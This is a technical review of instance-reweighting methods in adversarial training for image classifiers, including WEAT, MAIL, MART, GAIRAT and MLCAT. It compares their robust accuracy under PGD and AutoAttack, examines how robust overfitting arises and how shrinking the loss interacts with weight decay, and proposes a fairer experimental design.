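The hard image's weight is about three times the easy image's in WEAT and over 1,000 times in MART. In MAIL, the ratio is about 5 with the gentle slope and 20,000 with the steep one, so the slope matters at least as much as the decision to use margins. Cross-entropy already gives more emphasis to the hard image even with equal weights, because the gradient for the true class's logit on the attacked image is about 250 times as large as it is for the easy image.

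When easy images get low weights, normalisation raises the weights of the rest. In a batch of 128 with 96 copies of the easy image and 32 of the hard one, MAIL with s = 10 gives each hard copy a normalised weight of 4.0 and each easy copy a weight close to zero, so the network is in effect training on a quarter of the batch. With s = 2, the weights are 2.6 for hard copies and 0.48 for easy ones. Normalising WEAT in the same way gives 2.0 and 0.68.

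MART's very small weight on the easy image applies only to the divergence term. The boosted cross-entropy still trains the network on the attacked image at full weight, although that loss is only 0.003. With so little weight on the divergence, almost nothing keeps the natural and adversarial predictions close. Easy images have the widest energy gaps in SAT, so according to the energy explanation, MART nearly removes the divergence term where it would be most useful.

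WEAT differs more fundamentally on an image that the network gets confidently wrong. If a wrong class has a logit of 9 and all the other classes, including the true one, have −1, the energy is again −9.0. WEAT gives this image a weight of 0.11, the same as the easy image, whereas MART and the steep version of MAIL give it nearly 1. E(x) doesn't depend on the label, so it can be just as low for a confident mistake as for a confident correct prediction. Mirza and colleagues found that the margin correlates well with the joint energy, which does depend on the label, and less well with E(x). Confident mistakes on natural training images were rare in their SAT network, so the difference may matter little on a clean dataset. On a dataset with many wrong labels, giving such images a low weight could be an advantage.

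### Do hard images help or harm?

MART, GAIRAT, MAIL and WEAT all give hard images more weight, but Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to memorising those images. Dong, Liu and Shang report that their least stable images lie close to the decision boundary, where GAIRAT and MAIL also place the most weight. If removing these images prevents robust overfitting, giving them more weight might make it worse.

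Yu and colleagues blame robust overfitting on images with a small loss, and they present this as a disagreement with Dong, Xu and colleagues, who blame images with a large loss. Much of the disagreement may come from when each study measures difficulty. Suppose a network misclassifies an attacked image until epoch 120 of 200, then memorises it and classifies it correctly for the rest of training. Its learning stability is 0.4, which could place it among the less stable images that Dong, Xu and colleagues would remove as hard. But its loss is small at epoch 150, so Yu and colleagues would remove it as easy. Either removal would stop the network from memorising it further. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate fell. Comparing those images with the least stable ones would show how far the two groups overlap.

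However, timing doesn't explain everything. If memorising hard images causes the decline, removing high-loss images from epoch 100 onward should have reduced it considerably, but Yu and colleagues still found a clear decline. The network had already trained on those images for 100 epochs, and images with a moderate loss remained for it to memorise. Removing the least stable images from epoch 100 instead of from the beginning would test whether the delay matters.

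If hard images do become easy through memorisation, reweighting has two opposing effects. A high weight encourages memorisation by making the network fit a hard image sooner. Once the network is confident about the image, the weight falls, which reduces the pressure to increase that confidence and so limits how far memorisation goes, somewhat as softened labels do. In MAIL with s = 10, the weight of an image that moved from the hard example's values to the easy one's would fall from 0.95 to 0.00005 before normalisation. Both effects are much weaker in WEAT.

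Which effect is stronger could depend on network size. GAIRAT is based on the idea that a network with limited capacity should use it on vulnerable images, but that helps only if the network can learn them. Lee and Chung found far more robustly unlearnable images for a ResNet-18 than for a large Wide ResNet. Extra weight on hard images would therefore be more likely to encourage memorisation in the smaller network, which is the one Mirza and colleagues used to test WEAT.

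## Does reweighting reduce robust overfitting?

A reweighting method can raise a network's peak robust accuracy, reduce the fall after that peak, or make the network more robust to AutoAttack as well as PGD. Papers often conflate these effects. Robust overfitting is the fall after the peak, so only the second effect reduces it, and a smaller fall matters little if the robustness disappears under AutoAttack. To improve on early stopping, a method must also end training with higher robust accuracy than the best checkpoint of ordinary training.

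The table shows measurements for small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Mirza and colleagues (2025) report the 100-epoch results and the figures for DOM, and Yu and colleagues report the 200-epoch results for SAT and MLCAT. The weights in MAIL-AT and WEAT are normalised to average one. A dash means that the experiments discussed here don't include that figure.

| Method | Epochs | PGD, best to last | AutoAttack, best to last |
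|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 100 | 49.0% to 47.1% | 45.4% to 44.5% |
| MAIL-AT | 100 | 53.4% to 53.0% | 42.6% to 42.9% |
| TRADES | 100 | 52.7% to 52.4% | 49.5% to 49.2% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 100 | 53.1% to 52.6% | 49.4% to 49.1% |
| WEAT-ADV | 100 | 53.1% at both | 49.9% at both |
| SAT | 200 | 52.3% to 44.4% | 48.0% to 42.1% |
| MLCAT, rescaled loss | 200 | 56.9% at both | 28.1% to 26.9% |
| MLCAT, shifted weights | 200 | 58.5% to 57.7% | 50.7% to 50.3% |
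| DOM, removal | 200 | 55.5% to 52.5% | probably 42.9% to 32.9% |
| DOM, augmentation | 200 | 52.8% to 50.4% | 48.4% to 46.6% |
| MART | – | – | – |
| GAIRAT | – | – | – |

The 200-epoch runs are the better test of overfitting, because SAT lost 5.9 points under AutoAttack, compared with only 0.9 in the 100-epoch runs.

For MART, the available evidence covers only peak robust accuracy. In a CIFAR-100 ablation, Mirza and colleagues (2024) trained with adversarial cross-entropy plus the divergence term, with and without MART's weights on the divergence. AutoAttack accuracy was 23.7% with the weights and 24.0% without them. MART's boosted cross-entropy raised PGD accuracy from 27.3% to 28.2%, but AutoAttack accuracy stayed almost the same. Because β differed slightly between the weighted and unweighted runs (5 and 6), comparing them gives only weak evidence against the weights, but it gives no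 reason to think the weights improve accuracy.

### What happened to GAIRAT

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reported that GAIRAT made networks more robust than SAT did. It also claimed that combining GAIRAT's weights with an existing method for improving clean accuracy raised both clean and robust accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Pagnotta et al., 2021) then showed that a very small change to the PGD attack reduced GAIRAT's robust accuracy by a non-negligible amount.

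Hitaj and colleagues' attack multiplies the logits by a constant α, for example 10, before the softmax, but only while searching for the adversarial image. This changes the direction of the search without changing the network's predictions. They argue that GAIRAT's weights teach the network to ignore some training images and concentrate on others, which makes it look robust to ordinary PGD.

The scale may matter because of the gradient of cross-entropy. PGD pushes down the true class's logit and pushes up each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.2, its strongest rival 1.0 and the eight other classes 0.5 each. The rival's probability is only 0.14, so it receives 17% of the upward push, and the rest goes to classes that are further behind. Multiplying the logits by α = 10 raises the rival's share to 95%, so the attack concentrates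 on the class that can most easily overtake the true one.

GAIRAT could leave many images correctly classified but with fairly even probabilities, where ordinary PGD wastes much of its effort. Once PGD fails to change an image's prediction, the image's weight falls almost to zero, so training does little to widen the margin between the correct class and the strongest competing class. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the logits of GAIRAT networks. The problem would also be the opposite of the one Croce and Hein found, in which very large logits made the gradient vanish.

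A separate test supports the re-evaluation. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) attacked several methods with α set to 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and the robust accuracies of both GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall as α increased. The paper proposes a competing method, SOVR, so its authors had an interest in the result. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, SOVR had the lowest accuracy of the methods under this attack, but its accuracy was even lower under AutoAttack. Logit scaling can therefore expose a weakness in PGD, but a network that passes this test isn't necessarily robust.

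The published GAIR-RST model does well under AutoAttack, but its extra training images could account for all of the gain. Mirza and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same images without reweighting the loss.

### The same pattern in MAIL, DOM and MLCAT

On all four datasets that Mirza and colleagues tested, MAIL-AT ended training with higher accuracy than SAT under PGD but lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

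| Dataset | SAT, PGD | MAIL-AT, PGD | SAT, AutoAttack | MAIL-AT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 53.0% | 44.5% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.6% | 25.3% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| SVHN | 50.5% | 52.6% | 44.9% | 41.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.0% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 15.9% |

MAIL-AT reduces the decline, since its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.3 points after the best checkpoint while SAT's fell by 0.9. But SAT's last checkpoint is still more robust than MAIL-AT's, and SAT's best checkpoint is more robust than its last.

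MAIL-TRADES avoids this drop in accuracy, and its AutoAttack accuracies are very close to those of TRADES. This is probably because it keeps the divergence term at full weight, so confident images still influence training. When Mirza and colleagues applied the margin weights to both terms on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy was 23.3%, against 24.2% for the usual version. They suspect that reducing the weight of correctly classified images leaves the network open to targeted attacks, but they didn't investigate this further.

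Removing confident images seems to reduce robustness more. The version of DOM that removes them lost 3.0 points under PGD over 200 epochs and apparently about 10 under AutoAttack. In single-step training on CIFAR-10, it finished with 47.1% accuracy under PGD but only 17.1% under AutoAttack. The version that augments the same images finished with 50.1% and 42.5%, so keeping confident images in training in altered form preserved most of the robustness. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (2023), which introduced DOM, acknowledges that the augmentation version depends on the quality of the underlying augmentation.

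The rescaled version of MLCAT has the widest gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack. With a Wide ResNet on SVHN, its best checkpoint classified 79.0% of images correctly under PGD and 34.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.7% and 48.0% for SAT. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor result to logit scaling and say they designed this version to verify the cause of overfitting. The rescaling multiplies a small loss ℓ by ℓ_min/ℓ. For a confident image, the ordinary gradient for the true-class logit is close to ℓ, so the rescaled gradient is close to ℓ_min. With ℓ_min set to 1.5, training keeps pushing the logit up just as hard however confident the network becomes. This could produce the very large logits that hide gradients from PGD.

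Its best-to-last drop under AutoAttack was nevertheless only 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.9 for SAT. Judged by this drop alone, it would be one of the better remedies for robust overfitting, but its final network was 15 points less robust than SAT's.

### Does MLCAT's success support reweighting?

The version of MLCAT that shifts the network's weights is the clearest success in the first table. Its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.3%, 2.3 points above SAT's best checkpoint, so stopping SAT early can't match it. It also beat SAT's best checkpoint on SVHN (49.8% against 45.1%), on CIFAR-100 (25.3% against 23.6%) and with a larger network on CIFAR-10 (54.6% against 52.1%). Yu and colleagues averaged five runs, with standard deviations below 0.6 points.

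But this version applies a form of adversarial weight perturbation to images with a small loss, rather than reweighting the loss. Adversarial weight perturbation is known to improve robustness when applied to every image. The main tables compare this version only with SAT and the rescaled version, so they don't show whether selecting the images adds anything. Comparing perturbation on the selected images with perturbation on every image, at the same strength, would show whether it does.

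Yu and colleagues also ran a more direct test of giving easy images less weight. They inverted the rescaling, so that a loss below ℓ_min was multiplied by ℓ/ℓ_min instead of ℓ_min/ℓ. An image with a loss of 0.3 would then have a weight of 0.2. Robust accuracy still declined, and the network was less robust than one trained with SAT. This result casts some doubt on WEAT's approach, which also reduces the weight of easy images without removing them.

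It also seems to conflict with the removal experiment, in which leaving out small-loss images stopped the decline. But removal ends all training on an image once its loss falls to the cut-off, while the inverted rescaling only slows training. The network can still fit an image with a loss of 1.0 at two thirds of the usual strength. If memorisation mostly happens in this middle range, a scheme would have to reduce the weight early to prevent it. MAIL-AT's steep weights might do so, which would explain its small drop, but they also reduce robustness under AutoAttack.

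### What WEAT's tables measure

According to Mirza and colleagues' 2024 paper, WEAT matches the best methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and exceeds them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies for WEAT and for a normalised version from the 2025 paper.

| Dataset | TRADES | WEAT-NAT | WEAT-ADV | WEAT-ADV, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.46% | 49.02% | 49.75% | 49.85% |
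| CIFAR-100 | 24.29% | 24.88% | 25.63% | 24.26% |
| SVHN | 48.13% | 48.61% | 49.60% | 49.93% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.24% | 17.35% | 18.45% | 17.03% |

The 2024 figures are averages over five seeds, except on Tiny-ImageNet, where each is a single run. On CIFAR-10, WEAT-ADV's robust accuracy was 0.29 points higher than that of TRADES. The standard deviations were 0.04 and 0.20, so the difference probably isn't due to the choice of seeds. But it is very small, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Raising β in TRADES similarly increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 result is more impressive, because robust accuracy rose by 1.34 points with no loss of clean accuracy.

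Some of that gain comes from changes other than the weights. WEAT-ADV also computes cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the main CIFAR-100 result uses β = 7, whereas TRADES uses 6. The ablation lets us separate these changes.

| Loss on CIFAR-100 | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 56.31% | 28.53% | 24.29% |
| Cross-entropy moved to the attacked image | 55.45% | 29.38% | 24.59% |
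| WEAT's weights added | 57.31% | 30.64% | 25.43% |
| β raised to 7 | 56.57% | 30.90% | 25.63% |

Of the 1.34 points, 0.84 come from the weights, 0.30 from moving the cross-entropy, and 0.20 from the larger β. The split is approximate because the unweighted result of 24.59% apparently comes from one run, while the others are averages over five.

WEAT-NAT is simpler to compare with TRADES because it uses the same loss, attack and β and adds only the weights. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.44 points lower than that of TRADES on CIFAR-10, but 0.59 higher on CIFAR-100, 0.48 higher on SVHN and 0.11 higher on Tiny-ImageNet. The SVHN difference is well within the standard deviation of 1.10 for TRADES. Clean accuracy improved more clearly, by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on Tiny-ImageNet.

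All these figures come from the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on a validation set of images from a diffusion model. This avoids choosing checkpoints on the test set, but the tables therefore compare the methods at their peaks and leave out the rest of training. The paper's evidence that WEAT reduces robust overfitting is a plot of the average energy gap during training on CIFAR-100. WEAT's gap was closer to zero than those of TRADES and MAIL-TRADES, but all three were tiny compared with SAT's.

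The 2025 paper reports accuracy at both the best and last checkpoints. Normalised WEAT-ADV had the same accuracy at both on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and lost only 0.04 points under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet. But TRADES lost only 0.27 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on CIFAR-100, so there was little decline for WEAT to remove on those datasets. The paper's 200-epoch comparison does not include WEAT.

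### How much of the gain comes from a smaller loss?

In 2025, Mirza and colleagues suspected that part of the gain from MAIL-AT and WEAT came from shrinking the whole loss rather than from changing the balance between images. Mirza and Briglia, who both worked on the 2025 paper, had also led the work on WEAT, so the paper corrects their own method and is not an independent replication.

The control experiment trains with SAT but, instead of using either method's formula, gives every correctly classified image a weight of 0.00001 and every misclassified image a weight of 0.1. One version divides the weighted sum of losses by the number of images, which leaves the total small. The other divides it by the sum of the weights, which normalises the weights. The table gives accuracies at the best and last checkpoints.

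| Weights | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (SAT) | 49.0% to 47.1% | 45.4% to 44.5% | 23.9% to 22.6% | 21.0% to 20.8% |
| Not normalised | 53.7% to 53.3% | 43.8% to 43.5% | 31.9% to 31.7% | 17.0% at both |
| Normalised | 55.0% to 54.1% | 38.2% to 39.0% | 22.6% to 21.3% | 18.4% to 17.2% |

On CIFAR-10, reweighting improved PGD accuracy both with and without normalised weights, so Mirza and colleagues credit the low weights on correctly classified images. On CIFAR-100, only the version without normalisation, which has a small total loss, improved it, finishing 9.1 points above SAT. They attribute this gain to an indirect effect on weight decay. PGD accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell by only 0.2 points without normalisation, compared with 1.3 points for both SAT and the normalised version.

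Under AutoAttack, both versions were less robust than SAT at the end of training, by 1.0 and 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.9 and 3.6 points on CIFAR-100. The 9.1-point gain under PGD is therefore another case of apparent robustness. A rule as crude as giving misclassified images 10,000 times the weight of the others can raise the peak and shrink the drop under PGD while making the network easier to fool.

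The control is weaker evidence about WEAT itself, whose weights vary much more gently. Better evidence comes from comparing the two papers' results for WEAT-ADV. On CIFAR-100, normalising the weights lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 25.63% to 24.26% and clean accuracy from 56.6% to 54.5%. That removed the entire advantage over TRADES and put the network slightly below the 24.59% it reached without weights. Most of WEAT's gain on CIFAR-100 therefore seems to come from the smaller loss. The results on Tiny-ImageNet are similar, although the original result was a single run.

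The result doesn't hold on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, where normalised WEAT-ADV did slightly better than the original and stayed ahead of TRADES, by 0.4 and 1.8 points respectively. But WEAT-ADV also differs from TRADES in computing cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the ablation that separates this change from the weighting was run only on CIFAR-100.

The criticism applies to MAIL-AT only in implementations that skip the normalisation in Wang and colleagues' definition.

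### Why shrinking the loss changes training

Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so one might expect it to make no difference beyond slower training. Weight decay changes this. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and a loss multiplied by w, each step changes the network's parameters θ to

θ − η(w∇L + λθ) = θ − (ηw) · [∇L + (λ/w)θ]

The right-hand side is an ordinary step on the original loss, with the learning rate multiplied by w and the weight decay divided by w. The same holds with momentum, which only adds up past gradients.

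At the average training energy in Mirza and colleagues' SAT network, WEAT's weight is 0.13. With their usual maximum learning rate and weight decay, a weight of 0.13 on every image would be equivalent to training on the ordinary loss with

- a learning rate of 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.013
- a weight decay of 0.0005 / 0.13 = 0.0038

The parameters still shrink by the same proportion at each step, since the product of the two numbers hasn't changed. But the images' contribution to each update, which counteracts that shrinking, is only 13% of its usual size.

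The weights in unnormalised WEAT start near 0.42, where the equivalent weight decay is about 0.0012, and fall as the network becomes more confident. The equivalent weight decay therefore rises gradually and is highest late in training, when robust overfitting usually sets in. The figure of 0.13 is slightly below the average weight, because the weight rises faster at high energies than it falls at low ones. Allowing for the spread of energies in the SAT network gives an average of roughly 0.16.

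Shrinking the loss makes weight decay relatively stronger, which probably matters most in the last layer. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of most layers, so the size of the weights in those layers hardly affects the predictions. Shrinking the loss shrinks the gradients in those layers, but it also makes the weights smaller, and a given gradient changes the direction of smaller weights more. In the long run these two effects cancel. The last layer's output isn't rescaled, so stronger weight decay there gives smaller logits and less confident predictions. If overconfidence on hard images contributes to robust overfitting, this could reduce it in much the same way as softened labels.

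This remains a hypothesis, because Mirza and colleagues varied the weights but never the weight decay. Rice and colleagues found some evidence against it: ℓ2 penalties, which act much like weight decay, were among the least successful remedies they tried. But shrinking the loss also lowers the effective learning rate, so their result doesn't settle the question.

### Normalised weights are not neutral either

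Normalising the weights keeps their average at one, but the size of the gradient can still change. Hard images have larger gradients than easy ones, so moving weight towards them makes the total gradient larger.

In the previous section's example batch, almost all of the gradient comes from the hard images, so normalised WEAT roughly doubles the total gradient. By the argument above, this is like doubling the learning rate and halving the weight decay. MAIL with a steep slope roughly quadruples the total gradient.

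The effect is stronger in the control experiment. If a quarter of a batch is misclassified, normalisation gives those images a weight of 4.0, which is 40 times the 0.1 they get without it. On these images, the normalised version behaves like training with a maximum learning rate of 0.4 and a weight decay of 0.000125, and the unnormalised version like training with 0.01 and 0.005. Neither matches SAT. As the network learns and misclassifies fewer images, the normalised weights grow further.

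This also complicates the comparison of WEAT's two versions. The normalised version may have done worse on CIFAR-100 because its loss was effectively too large, so its result might underestimate what the energy weights can do. The missing experiment is simply to train with equal weights and multiply the whole loss by a constant such as 0.13.

### Designing a fair test

An experiment would need at least five kinds of training run, all using the same network, attack and loss function, to separate the effect of the choice of images from the effect of the size of the loss.

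| Run | Weight on each image | What the run controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One | – |
| Reweighted | The scheme's weight, with an average of one | – |
| Shuffled | The same weights, reassigned at random within each batch | Uneven weights |
| Scaled | The scheme's average weight before normalisation, for every image | A smaller loss |
| Tuned | One, with the best weight decay and learning rate | Ordinary tuning |

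The shuffled run keeps the same weights but assigns them to images at random. If it works as well as the reweighted run, energy or margin isn't helping to pick the right examples. Shuffling doesn't control for the larger gradient on hard images, so the reweighted run should also be repeated with the weights rescaled to match the baseline's average gradient.

Every run should get the same number of attempts at tuning weight decay and the learning rate. For WEAT, the search should include the values worked out above, a learning rate of 0.013 with a weight decay of 0.0038. Otherwise, a method could perform better merely because the default weight decay suits it better.

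Training should last long enough for the baseline's robust accuracy to fall substantially. Yu and colleagues' 200-epoch schedule is long enough, since SAT lost 5.9 points under AutoAttack. Researchers should choose the best checkpoint on held-out images, using an attack that doesn't rely on cross-entropy alone, and report AutoAttack accuracy for both that checkpoint and the last one. The logit-scaling attack is an additional check that takes little compute, and the average size of the logits would show whether a method works by making the network less confident.

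It would be sensible to run each experiment with at least five seeds, because the standard deviation for TRADES on SVHN exceeded one point. The test set also adds uncertainty. An accuracy near 50% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.5 points, which is larger than WEAT's advantage on CIFAR-10. Comparing the methods image by image on the same test set would reduce this error.

Reweighting would pass if its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell less than in the shuffled, scaled and tuned runs, and if its final network were more robust than the tuned run's best checkpoint.
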